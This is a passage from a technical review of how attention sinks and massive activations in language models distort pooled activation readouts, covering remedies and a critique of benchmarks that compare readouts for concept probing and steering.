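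With some other readouts, longer texts don't reduce the distortion. If a readout weights tokens by the attention they receive and the start token gets half the weight, that token contributes nearly 1,500 to the result regardless of text length. Max pooling each coordinate keeps the 2,557 in every text. That value cancels in a mean difference even when lengths differ, but it still dominates cosine similarity.

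### Full stops, newlines and ordinary words

It may seem sufficient to leave the first token out of the average. For some models it is, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found three patterns:

| Where massive activations occur | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters and words such as "and", "from" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

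In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the four massive activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The last two have almost the same ratio as the first two, which suggests that a second token carries the same pattern at about three tenths of the size. If the smaller pair is at the full stop, that token's vector has a length of about 930, and the averages of two unrelated 20-token texts would still have a cosine similarity of 0.87 after dropping only the first token from each.

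This also affects readouts that involve no averaging. If a text for LLaMA2-7B is a single sentence, its last token is also the first full stop, and a last-token readout returns a vector in which ordinary content contributes very little to the length. Marks and Tegmark took their truth directions from full stops in LLaMA2-13B, where massive activations occur only at the first token. The same procedure might have worked less well on the smaller model.

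Owen and colleagues examined more models and found that massive activations also occurred at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. Because these are content words, a list of punctuation marks and function words will not catch every affected token. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B with a start token.

The location of massive activations can also change with the prompt. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) removed or moved the start token in Mistral-7B. Without a start token, the massive activations were at the first full stop. With the start token in its usual place, they were at the start token instead. Inserting the start token after the first full stop produced them at both tokens. A rule tested on prompts with a start token may therefore fail on the same texts without one.

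### When the first word becomes the sink

Whether leaving the start token out of the prompt avoids the problem depends on the model. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured the percentage of attention heads that give the first position more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Model | With start token | Without | Without, ignoring the first two layers |
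|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 95.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 90.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 1.92 |

In the Llama models, whatever token comes first takes over as the sink within two layers. In Mistral, the first position stops being a sink, which fits Oh and colleagues' finding that the massive activations move to the full stop. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because later tokens could always attend to Llama's start token, while Mistral was trained with a sliding window that moves past it. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma-7B and Gemma-2 once they removed the start token.

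Peng and colleagues explain how a Llama model can recognise the first token without a special symbol. Every other token averages the value vectors of several tokens, and averaging makes the result shorter because the vectors partly cancel. The first token has only its own value vector, so nothing cancels. Write $p_i$ for the attention weights and suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $\beta$ with a common direction. The expected squared length of the attention output is then

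$$\beta^2+(1-\beta^2)\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_i p_i^2\Bigr].$$

The sum equals 1 at the first token and is smaller wherever attention is spread over several tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the average length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at token index 64. The feed-forward networks that follow amplify this modest difference.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified the trigger for massive activations more precisely. They gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens with no start token. In the sequence they print, the Czech word "stejně" came first. Just before the second layer's feed-forward network, one coordinate of that word's vector was 8.8 and all the others were below 2 in magnitude. When they put a large value into that coordinate of a random vector,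 the network produced massive activations of up to about 400. Putting a large value into either of two other coordinates did not produce them. They found a similar trigger in six models from four families.

By the middle layers, the vector at the first position retains little information about the word there. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the vectors at this position have a cosine similarity near 1 across texts after two layers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same convergence in Qwen3-4B, which doesn't use a start token. Once the massive activations had formed, the first token's vector was nearly the same across tasks and inputs and changed little from layer to layer.

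The massive activations at the first token can mislead anyone who reads the vector at a concept's name. A researcher might give Qwen3-4B the one-word prompts "sadness" and "joy" and find that the model appears to represent them identically. If each word is one token, this happens because both are first tokens. If a word is split into several pieces, only the first piece is affected directly. Busigin and Pinter's experiments suggest that in Llama-2-7B the first piece passes most of its information to the last one by the second layer's attention step, just before the massive activations form. Longer words take more layers to assemble, so they may lose some information. Putting any fixed phrase in front of the word avoids the risk.

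To protect an average, it is safer to keep the start token in the prompt and leave it out of the average than to remove it from the prompt. Removing it made all the Gemma models predict text less well and raised Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss from 2.66 to 2.79, although Mistral's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Removing it also makes the sink less constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues normally ran texts without a start token, and the sink activation they measured in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141 between texts. In an average over 20 tokens, this adds variation of about 7 in one coordinate, which a real start token would not cause.

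### Chat markers and end markers

Markers at the front of a chat prompt distort an average even if they have no massive activations, because their vectors are the same in every prompt. A default system prompt, which tells the model how to behave, has the same effect and is often longer than the message. Suppose it has 40 tokens, the message has 7, and each part has an average vector of length 20. Two unrelated messages then have a cosine similarity of

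$$\frac{40^2}{40^2+7^2}\approx 0.97,$$

almost as bad as with one start token in a 20-token text. No test for unusually long vectors would detect this, because every vector has an ordinary length.

Activations at the markers after the message vary with its content, but including them mixes information about the planned reply into the average. In the harpsichord prompt, averaging over the message and the two markers after it gives those markers two ninths of the weight.

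It is less clear whether an end marker is itself a sink. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount that attention heads in the middle layers of BERT, which has no causal mask, attend heavily to the separator token at the end of a text. In a decoder, tokens cannot attend to a marker that comes after them, so a final marker has little use as a sink. However, Oh and colleagues' start token developed massive activations even at the end of a text, where it was no more useful as a sink. Gu and colleagues also note that models trained without a separate start token use the end marker as one.

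Templates can also introduce a second sink. If the template and the tokenizer both add a start token, the prompt begins with two. Gu and colleagues proved that, with common position encodings such as Llama's, identical tokens at the start of a text all have identical vectors, and in this case they all have massive activations. Dropping only the first token from the average leaves the distortion almost unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, if a newline in the template comes before the message's first full stop, the massive activations will probably be at the newline.

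Most published measurements cover start tokens and punctuation, and most are of attention or vector length rather than averages, so it is better to measure a particular chat template's effect than to assume it. Running a few dozen different messages through the model and recording the length of each position's vector, and how similar that vector is across messages, will show which vectors are very long and which are constant.

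### Removing the distortion

Masking by position leaves chosen tokens, such as the start token and the template, out of the average. It is exact when the researcher knows where the unwanted tokens are, and it doesn't depend on the content of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues' rule of averaging from the 50th token onwards is a strict version, which also leaves out the first full stop in most texts. For a fixed template, masking should be the first step, since other remedies don't remove constant tokens whose vectors have ordinary length.

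Masking by size finds the remaining long vectors. Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. For models that process images, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a rule that marks a token when any coordinate known to be affected exceeds 20 times the vector's root-mean-square value. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) compares the two rules on Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles video, audio and text. In deeper layers, the root-mean-square rule marked most tokens as sinks, including tokens for objects the question was about, while the rule from Sun, Chen and colleagues typically found one per layer.

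For averaging, a simpler rule is to drop tokens whose vectors are more than ten times as long as the text's median:

```
# hidden: one text, tokens x width
# keep: True for the tokens of the text itself
h = hidden.float()
length = h.norm(dim=-1)
keep = keep & (length < 10 * length[keep].median())
vector = h[keep].mean(dim=0)
```

The factor of ten is a judgement, but the long vectors in LLaMA2-7B far exceed it. The rule loses useful information when the long vector belongs to a token with content. In LLaMA2-7B, it would discard the full stop of "My harpsichord sounds awful.", one of the two tokens that can reflect the complaint. It could also drop more tokens from one class than the other if the classes differ in punctuation.

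Scaling every token's vector to length 1 before averaging keeps all tokens and requires no threshold. It also resembles the model's own normalisation, which is a principled reason to prefer it when studying what later layers receive. Agarwal's benchmark includes this readout. However, it discards any information in the lengths of ordinary vectors, and a mean difference computed this way is in different units from the residual stream, so the experimenter has to choose the steering strength again. Scaling only the finished average to length 1 does not reduce the distortion.

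Another option, used by Wang, Isola and Cheung, is to cap each coordinate before averaging. This reduces the massive values to an ordinary size and leaves the rest of the token's vector in place, which may preserve some content at a full stop. Deleting only the two affected coordinates is less thorough, since the fifth-largest value in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state mentioned above was still 157.

Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its average over all texts and dividing by its standard deviation, stops one coordinate from dominating cosine similarity. But if texts differ in length, the affected coordinate still varies with $1/T$, so a probe can recover the length from it.

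This example compares the remedies on two unrelated texts of 20 tokens each. Each text has a start token whose vector has length 2,968, a full stop whose vector has length 930 and points in the same direction, and 18 ordinary tokens. For simplicity, all ordinary tokens within a text have the same vector, of length 20. The correct cosine similarity between the texts is 0.

| Treatment | Cosine similarity |
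|---|---|
| Average all tokens | 0.99 |
| Average all tokens, then scale the result to length 1 | 0.99 |
| Drop the first token | 0.87 |
| Drop tokens more than ten times the median length | 0 |
| Scale each token to length 1, then average | 0.01 |
| Cap each coordinate at 5, then average | less than 0.01 |

The last three remedies all work in this example, so the choice between them depends on smaller considerations, such as whether the full stop contains anything worth keeping. For a particular project, comparing the chosen readout with and without a remedy, on held-out texts of varying length, is a better guide than the arithmetic, which doesn't show which remedy gives the best concept directions. Most experiments on massive activations don't show this either, because they change the model and then measure how well it predicts text or answers questions.

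All these remedies should be applied to saved copies of the vectors, because a hook that zeroes massive activations while the model is running can ruin its predictions. Owen and colleagues found that this raised Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9 to 6,249. Other models were barely affected, with Phi-4 going from 6.08 to 6.23, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell in advance which models would be harmed.

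The number format can also distort an average. In Gemma-3, massive activations can exceed 65,536, which is beyond the range of the common 16-bit format float16, so the software stores infinity instead. One infinite value makes the average infinite in that coordinate. Converting to 32 bits afterwards doesn't recover the original value, so the model has to run in a format with a larger range.

### Designs that separate sinks from massive activations

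Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but only massive activations distort an average. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different kinds of normalisation and found that some had sinks without massive activations. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. When Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a smooth squashing function in place of normalisation, the largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, but attention remained concentrated on a few tokens.

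Gated attention lets a head reduce its own output directly, so it can contribute little without putting its attention on a sink token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report results by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model. A separate gate for each head cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. With the shared gate, a plain average should therefore be much safer, but an attention-weighted readout would still give the first token far too much weight.

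Developers use such gates in released models, including Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters). But Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in their models of about one million parameters, so it may depend on scale. Other new designs retain sinks. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* that MiniMax's sparse attention, which selects blocks of earlier tokens for each query, selects the same early block for nearly every query.

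Peng and colleagues propose making the separation explicit by reserving some coordinates of the residual stream for the first token and giving the rest to all other tokens. In a model trained this way, removing the first token's contribution from an average would only require deleting its coordinates. Until designs like this are common, a model's age is a poor guide to whether its averages are distorted, but checking the vector lengths takes only a few minutes.

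### Whether a sink can contain information about the input

Some work on models that process images or video appears to contradict the view that sinks are empty. Yoo and colleagues argue that the sink in Qwen2.5-Omni provides a global signal that shapes every other token's output. They removed the largest coordinate from the sink's keys, which largely stopped other tokens from attending to it. Accuracy fell from 65.79% to 61.31% on one video test and from 54.14% to 48.62% on another.

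This shows that the model uses the sink, but a model can also use a constant. Yoo and colleagues describe the signal as a shared bias added to every token, much the same role that Sun, Chen and colleagues gave to massive activations. A bias that is the same for all inputs doesn't help distinguish one text from another.

Whether a sink can carry information about the input depends on what it can attend to. In *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), sinks that formed in a vision encoder, where every image patch can attend to every other, reflected the main object in the image, such as a cat or a person. The model in *Let ViT Speak* (2026) allows two-way attention among image tokens and applies a causal mask only to the text, so the first image token can draw on the whole image and could hold a summary for the text tokens to use. By contrast, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that the image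 tokens that act as sinks inside the language model were almost the same for different images, with similarities above 0.95.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, lifted the causal mask for the start token alone, at one layer, so that it could draw on the rest of the prompt, including the image and the instructions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on four image benchmarks rose from 72.62% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 74.27%. The start token could hold a summary of the prompt, but only after this change to the mask.

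Leaving the start token out of the average therefore loses no information in a text-only decoder with an ordinary causal mask. In a vision-language model, the token's vector may change with the image, which is worth checking before excluding the token.

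## What controlled comparisons found

Many of the results so far come from studies that changed the readout along with the prompt, the layer or the training method. Three comparisons kept the texts and the model fixed and varied the readout. The largest, Agarwal's benchmark, tests 19 readouts on 17 concepts, including bureaucratic style, toxicity, hedging (words such as "perhaps") and conditional statements, in the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

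The corpus has 37,693 passages, nearly all 300 to 500 tokens long. The exceptions are toxic posts, which have a minimum length of 15 to 30 tokens, and polite messages, which have 8 to 128 tokens. The table shows 14 of the 19 readouts, with their average AUROC over all concepts and models and their average rank among all 19, where 1 is best.

| Readout | Average AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
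| Hierarchical mean (four chunks) | 0.7799 | 4.70 |
| Mean over the ten most predictive attention heads | 0.7727 | 6.76 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.7702 | 7.82 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.7700 | 6.97 |
| Mean of vectors scaled to length 1 | 0.7692 | 7.97 |
| Mean over the final subword of every word | 0.7688 | 7.06 |
| Mean over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.7684 | 6.85 |
| Mean over the last 16 tokens | 0.7659 | 12.30 |
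| One random token | 0.7649 | 7.88 |
| Last token | 0.7640 | 13.12 |
| Mean over the last 4 tokens | 0.7597 | 13.42 |
| Largest value of each coordinate | 0.7475 | 11.64 |
| Mean weighted by word rarity | 0.6057 | 16.45 |
| First token | 0.5018 | 13.00 |

Agarwal concludes that the hierarchical mean is the most reliable default and that the last token is significantly worse. The detailed results do support using an average rather than the last token on long passages, but they give little reason to prefer one broad average to another.

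Some of the 19 rules also duplicate each other or differ from their descriptions. Agarwal acknowledges that a rule based on grammatical dependencies found no dependencies in any passage and used the plain mean every time. On Gemma, the attention-weighted mean and the rule based on attention heads have identical scores for every concept. The two rules with the same first-token formula have different scores, 0.50 and 0.66.

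The "random token" may not be a single token either. It reached an AUROC of 1.0000 for bureaucratic style in Llama and Gemma, even though a single random token should sometimes be one of the first few words, before much of the style is apparent. Its scores are also very close to those of the mean (0.8772 and 0.8782 for film reviews in Llama), so the code may average over many random tokens.

### Why the winner should have tied with the mean

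By its published formula, the hierarchical rule equals the plain mean whenever four divides the text's length $T$, as in the earlier example with 400 tokens. Otherwise the first three chunks have $\lceil T/4\rceil$ tokens each and the last is slightly shorter. With 401 tokens, the chunks have 101, 101, 101 and 98 tokens. The last chunk gets a weight of 25% instead of the 24.4% it has in the plain mean, so the two readouts differ by

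$$\phi_{\text{hier}}-\phi_{\text{mean}}\approx 0.0056\left(\bar c_4-\frac{\bar c_1+\bar c_2+\bar c_3}{3}\right),$$

where $\bar c_1$ to $\bar c_4$ are the chunk means. For texts of 300 to 500 tokens, the factor in front never exceeds 0.0075. A change this small should hardly affect a probe.

The hierarchical mean and the plain mean can differ more on the short texts, but the hierarchical mean had no consistent advantage there. It beat the plain mean by 0.005 on toxicity in Llama but did worse on toxicity in Gemma and on politeness in both models.

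The hierarchical mean's lead over the plain mean comes from long passages, and much of it comes from a single concept, conditional statements. For that concept, the hierarchical mean raises the AUROC from 0.42 to 0.49 in Llama and from 0.42 to 0.53 in Gemma. These gains account for about a third of its overall lead in Llama and over three quarters in Gemma, but neither readout detects conditional statements usefully.

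The next table leaves out conditional statements and the five concepts that Agarwal classes as hardest, and averages over the other eleven.

| Readout | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean | 0.959 | 0.963 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.956 | 0.963 |
| Last token | 0.950 | 0.943 |

The lead over the plain mean nearly disappears, while both averages stay ahead of the last token.

The formula cannot explain the hierarchical mean's results on conditional statements, so the code may not follow it exactly. It may give extra weight to the end of the passage. For instance, chunks of $\lfloor T/4\rfloor$ tokens can leave one to three tokens over, and if these formed a fifth chunk, they would get a fifth of the total weight. This would fit the scores for conditional statements, where the hierarchical mean falls between the plain mean and the last token in both Llama and Gemma. It should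 be easy to check, since Agarwal lists the code and stored activations among the released materials and estimates that testing a new readout on them takes one or two GPU-hours.

### How many differences are significant

To decide which readouts really differ, Agarwal compares their average ranks with a Nemenyi test. Two readouts differ significantly if their ranks are further apart than the critical distance

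$$\mathrm{CD}=q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $k$ is the number of readouts, $N$ the number of independent cases and $q$ a constant from a statistical table. More independent cases make the distance smaller. With an effective $N$ of 12.1, Agarwal gives a critical distance of 8.069.

The hierarchical mean ranks 8.42 places above the last token, which exceeds the critical distance, but the plain mean's lead of 6.15 places falls short of it. Agarwal reports 77 significant pairs, but the published ranks yield only 15 at this distance. To get 77, the critical distance would have to be about 4.8, and the plain mean would then also be significantly better than the last token. The benchmark's original plan gives a critical distance of 3.9, which corresponds to treating all 51 combinations of concept and model as independent and would produce 90 significant pairs.

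The ranks are a questionable measure here. The first token, which has no information about the passage, ranks slightly above the last token (13.00 versus 13.12). Several concepts have AUROCs of around 0.4 with most readouts, so an uninformative 0.5 ranks first on them. For causation in Llama, the first token's 0.499 was the best of all 19 scores.

### The advantage on concepts of medium difficulty

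For six concepts of medium difficulty, where the choice of readout should matter most, Agarwal reports that the hierarchical mean beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for every concept and model. The benchmark's own detailed scores contradict this. The table shows the hierarchical mean's AUROC minus the last token's.

| Concept | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Politeness | +0.02 | +0.02 |
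| Frustration | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Film-review sentiment | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Numerical precision | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Conditional statements | −0.20 | −0.22 |

Averaging usually helps on these concepts, but by less than Agarwal states. The last token performs better in three of the twelve comparisons, and toxicity is the only concept within the reported range in both models.

The result for conditional statements is very different from the rest. The last token has an AUROC of 0.69 in Llama and 0.75 in Gemma, and averaging the last few tokens does even better. The score falls as the average includes more of the passage.

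| Tokens averaged | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Last 8 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Last 16 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Words such as "if" and "unless" can occur anywhere in a passage, and there is no obvious reason why a model would gather information about them in the last four tokens but not the last sixteen. More likely, the positive and negative passages end differently, perhaps because of how Agarwal rewrote or cut them. If so, the last token's best result comes from the kind of imbalance in endings that can contaminate a concept direction. Without this concept, the last token would trail the plain mean by 0.007 in Llama instead of leading by 0.010, and by 0.032 in Gemma instead of 0.011.

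### Scores below chance

For causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality, the AUROC averaged over readouts and models is between 0.39 and 0.41. Agarwal calls such concepts near chance and concludes that the models don't represent them well enough for any readout to find. But with 700 texts per class, the standard error of an AUROC is only about 0.015, so 0.39 is far below the chance level of 0.5. In Mistral, the average over the last eight tokens scored 0.23 for causation. These probes have learned a signal that reliably ranks the texts in the wrong order.

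All of these concepts use rewritten pairs, in which the negative text is the positive one without its marker words. A likely explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that cross-validation splits the pairs across folds. If the five folds are random, a held-out text's counterpart is in the training set, with the opposite label, about four times out of five. The two texts are nearly identical, so the probe tends to give the held-out text its counterpart's label.

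The effect is easiest to work out for a mean difference. Suppose passage $i$ has the vector $c_i+\delta/2$ in its original form and $c_i-\delta/2$ after rewriting, where $c_i$ is its content relative to the average passage and $\delta$ is the effect of the marker words. If both versions are in the training set, $c_i$ cancels. If the original is held out and its twin is not, the mean difference contains the term $-c_i/n$, where $n$ is the number of training texts per class. This lowers the original's score by $\lVert c_i\rVert^2/n$. A held-out rewritten text gains the same amount. On average, the held-out originals then score higher than the held-out rewrites by

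$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2-\frac{2\lVert c\rVert^2}{n},$$

with $\lVert c\rVert$ the typical length of the content vectors. With 560 training texts per class, this is negative whenever $\delta$ is shorter than about 6% of $c$. Deleting a few connectives from a 400-token passage could easily change its average by less than that.

The scores fit this explanation. With the plain mean in Llama, six of the seven concepts with rewritten pairs score below 0.5. The seventh, frustration, scores 0.87, perhaps because softening an angry review changes more than a few words. All ten concepts with separately collected texts score above 0.87. Keeping both versions of a passage in the same fold would remove the problem. Until that is done, the benchmark cannot show whether these concepts are hard to read or which readout is best for them.

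### Scores near the maximum

Several of the separately collected concepts are too easy to detect because their positive and negative examples come from different sources. The bureaucratic passages are summaries of bills, and the negative examples are Yelp reviews. For academic tone, Agarwal compares paper abstracts with Reddit posts, and for narrative, stories with Wikipedia articles. Agarwal intended to stop probes from learning a text's source instead of the concept, but when each class has its own source, the source alone identifies the class. Almost any readout can tell a bill summary from a restaurant review, so these concepts provide little evidence about which readout is better.

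The rule that scored 0.66 with a first-token formula is further evidence of such clues. It probably uses the passage's own first token, the one after the start token. Because of the causal mask, that token's vector can reflect only the opening word, or part of it. Yet the rule's AUROC was 1.0000 for planning in both Llama and Gemma, and about 0.99 for depression. If the rule does use this token, the opening word alone is nearly always enough to identify the class.

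Differences in source may also explain the poor result for the mean weighted by word rarity. This rule gives a word with frequency $p$ the weight $a/(a+p)$, where $a$ is 0.001, and then removes the direction along which the pooled vectors vary most. Removing that direction is a more likely cause of the rule's 0.61 average score than the low weight of common words, which is Agarwal's explanation. The mean over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs drops most of those words entirely and still scores 0.77. If half the texts are bills and half are restaurant reviews, the direction of greatest variation is probably the difference between them, and removing it discards the information the probe relies on. The rule does much better when both classes come from the same source. For toxicity in Gemma, it scored 0.934, the highest of all 19 readouts.

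### What the unit-length average implies

The benchmark also roughly tests how much very long vectors, such as those of start tokens, distort an average. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging removes the extra weight their length gives them, but hardly changed the scores: from 0.7673 to 0.7675 in Llama, from 0.7751 to 0.7733 in Gemma, and from 0.7676 to 0.7669 in Mistral.

The size of the sink vectors therefore seems to matter little for supervised probes on long passages of similar length, as one would expect, since a probe can ignore a constant. Scaling made little difference even for toxic posts, which can be much shorter and so give the start token a larger share of the average. It raised the AUROC by 0.010 in Llama and lowered it by 0.004 in Gemma. The result doesn't apply to cosine similarity or to datasets in which the two classes differ in length. The Llama scores are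 also a weak test because they come from a layer near the end of the model, where the massive activations may already have disappeared.

### Whether the last token had a fair chance

The last token was at a disadvantage in this benchmark in at least two ways. Agarwal cut the passages to 300 to 500 tokens, as counted by Llama's tokenizer, and does not mention requiring them to end with a complete sentence. If many stop mid-sentence, their last token is an arbitrary word in an unfinished clause. The models also received the passages without a closing question or phrase that might have led them to represent the concept at the end.

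The other disadvantage comes from the choice of layer. For each model, Agarwal tried three layers and kept the one where the plain mean scored highest. This avoids deliberately favouring the hierarchical mean, but it does favour averages over readouts that might work better at another depth. Agarwal argues that the choice hardly matters because scores at different layers correlate at 0.96 to 0.99. However, those correlations are calculated across all combinations of concept and readout. Bureaucratic style scores near 1 and causation near 0.4 at any layer, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if the ranking of readouts within each concept changes between layers.

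The last token still did well in Llama, where its average of 0.7768 was third best of the 19 and above the plain mean's 0.7673. It did worse in Gemma (0.7642) and Mistral (0.7509). Much of the Llama result came from conditional statements, but film reviews also contributed.

### Construction methods and steering

Agarwal also compared methods for turning pooled vectors into a concept direction. The average AUROC across all concepts, readouts and models was 0.737 for the mean difference, 0.731 for logistic regression, 0.706 for principal components, and 0.591 for a method based on *Representation Engineering*. The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.147, about nine times the gap between the hierarchical mean and the last token. Agarwal concludes that how the direction is constructed matters more than the readout.

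This comparison is between the best and worst construction methods, but between the best readout and one in the middle of the table. The best and worst readouts differ by 0.278. Choosing between sensible options has little effect for either decision, since the mean difference beats logistic regression by 0.006 and the plain mean beats the last token by the same amount. Avoiding the methods that did badly therefore matters more than choosing between the sensible ones.

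The steering results are weak for every readout. Agarwal added each direction at 12 strengths and generated text from ten prompts. Averaged over models, steering usually changed the share of tokens that a classifier assigned to the concept by no more than 0.05. Readouts typically differed by 0.005 to 0.015, which Agarwal considers barely distinguishable from the randomness of generation. The plain mean and the unit-length mean were the most consistent. The two attention-based rules, which came second and third at detection, had effects near zero or slightly negative.

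Perfect detection of a concept does not guarantee consistent steering. The plain mean detected bureaucratic style with an AUROC of 1.0000 in all three models, but steering with the corresponding direction lowered the share of bureaucratic tokens by 0.095 in Llama, hardly changed it in Gemma, and raised it by 0.214 in Mistral.

Agarwal attributes the gap between detection and steering to a fundamental limit in the models' representations. The choice of layer is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, because the benchmark's steering results come from the layer chosen for detection. In Llama this is layer 31, the last or second to last of 32 depending on where the count starts. A vector added there can shift the next-token probabilities, but almost no layers remain to process it. In Mistral it is layer 16, which leaves half the model to process the vector, and the large positive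 effect on bureaucratic style occurred there. The difference between sources may also matter, since a direction that separates bills from restaurant reviews may not make a model write more bureaucratically.

The benchmark's third measure divides the increase in a neighbouring concept by the increase in the intended one, so a value below 1 means steering was reasonably specific. Agarwal computes it only when the intended concept changed by more than 0.01, and only four concepts met this condition often enough for their ratios to be interpretable. Those ratios were generally near or below 1. But the condition ignores the sign of the change, so steering that reduces both concepts can have the same ratio as steering that increases both.

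### Complete answers and reviews

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares readouts on texts that end naturally. It uses chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B but omits the chat template, so the last token belongs to the text itself. The two concepts are truthfulness, using TruthfulQA questions each followed by a true or false answer, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews.

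Its directions start from the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ and correct for how much the vectors vary within each class:

$$w\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot among texts with the same label, and a very large $\lambda$ leaves just the mean difference.

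For truthfulness, the last token beat the average over tokens by about 0.01 AUROC. For sentiment, the average did better by about as much, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Taking the highest token score lowered AUROC by up to 0.10, but the direction used there was fitted only at the last token.

The last token may have had a small advantage from the choice of layer. The experiments used a layer chosen in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth. In a sweep over ten depths, last-token detection at that layer, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of its best in every model. So this comparison used a layer that suits the last token, while the benchmark used one that suits the mean. Neither tuned the layer separately for each readout, and the choice of layer could easily change the results by 0.01.

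### Single sentences about companies

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the best readout depended on the concept. The study classified sentences from company reports and news articles as relevant or not to environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 annotated sentences for each. It trained a linear probe at every layer except the earliest and combined the probes' scores with a logistic regression, which avoids choosing a single layer.

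| Concept | Best readout | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Last token | Qwen-3-8B | 0.951 |
| Social | Largest value of each coordinate | Qwen-3-8B | 0.922 |
| Governance | Largest value of each coordinate | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.864 |

The differences behind this table are small. Each winner is the best of 12 combinations of four models and three readouts. For environmental content, the four models scored between 0.943 and 0.951, each with the readout that did best on validation data, and each score has a margin of error of 0.010. For governance, the readout chosen on validation data had an accuracy of 0.860 in Llama, compared with 0.864 for the largest coordinate values. That gap is a quarter of the margin of error for governance, so the study gives little reason to use a different readout for governance than for environmental content.

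Part of the reason may be that the answer can mostly be predicted from individual words. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.856 for governance, less than a percentage point below the best probe. When vocabulary is enough to predict most of the answer, any readout that preserves it will score about the same.

The prompts also helped the last-token readout, unlike those in Agarwal's benchmark. The experimenters placed each sentence inside a fixed statement that directed the model towards the concept, and chose the wording for each model and concept from two to nine candidates. Reading the end of such a prompt is similar to reading a position that the researcher adds to the text, and the score depends partly on the statement.

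### Why the comparisons disagree

The type of concept partly explains this pattern. The truth of a short answer may become clear only when the answer is complete, so the last token is a natural place to look for it. Style shows throughout a passage, and averaging over tokens preserves it well. For numerical precision, digits distinguish the positive passages, since the negative ones contain none. In Llama, taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens worked better for this concept (0.993) than the mean (0.977) or the last token (0.963), presumably because a few numbers are enough to identify a passage.

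Text length matters less consistently than the dilution argument suggests. Toxic posts are among the shortest texts in the benchmark, yet the plain mean beat the last token by 0.07 on them in both Llama and Gemma, its clearest advantage among the medium concepts. Even a short insult early in a post may leave a signal in the vectors of most later tokens. The last token may be a hashtag or punctuation mark.

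How the texts end probably explains more. The last token was slightly better than the mean after complete answers to questions, and it performed best for environmental sentences inside a fixed prompt. It did worse on passages cut to a token limit. No study has compared complete endings with arbitrary cuts on the same passages, so the size of this effect is unknown. A simple test would be to shorten each passage in Agarwal's corpus to its last full stop and run the probes again.

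Even concept, length and ending together leave some results unexplained. On the same film reviews, Llama and Gemma favoured different readouts.

| Readout | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.934 | 0.905 |
| Last 4 tokens | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Last 16 tokens | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| All tokens | 0.878 | 0.922 |

Every wider average does worse than the last token alone in Llama but better in Gemma. The texts are the same, so the cause must be in the models or the layers. The Llama vectors come from the end of the network, and the Gemma vectors come from about two thirds of the way through. Attention may not bring a review's overall verdict to its final token until those later layers. Comparing the readouts at several depths in each model would show whether the model or the layer depth causes the reversal.

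## Whether the position that reads best is one the model uses

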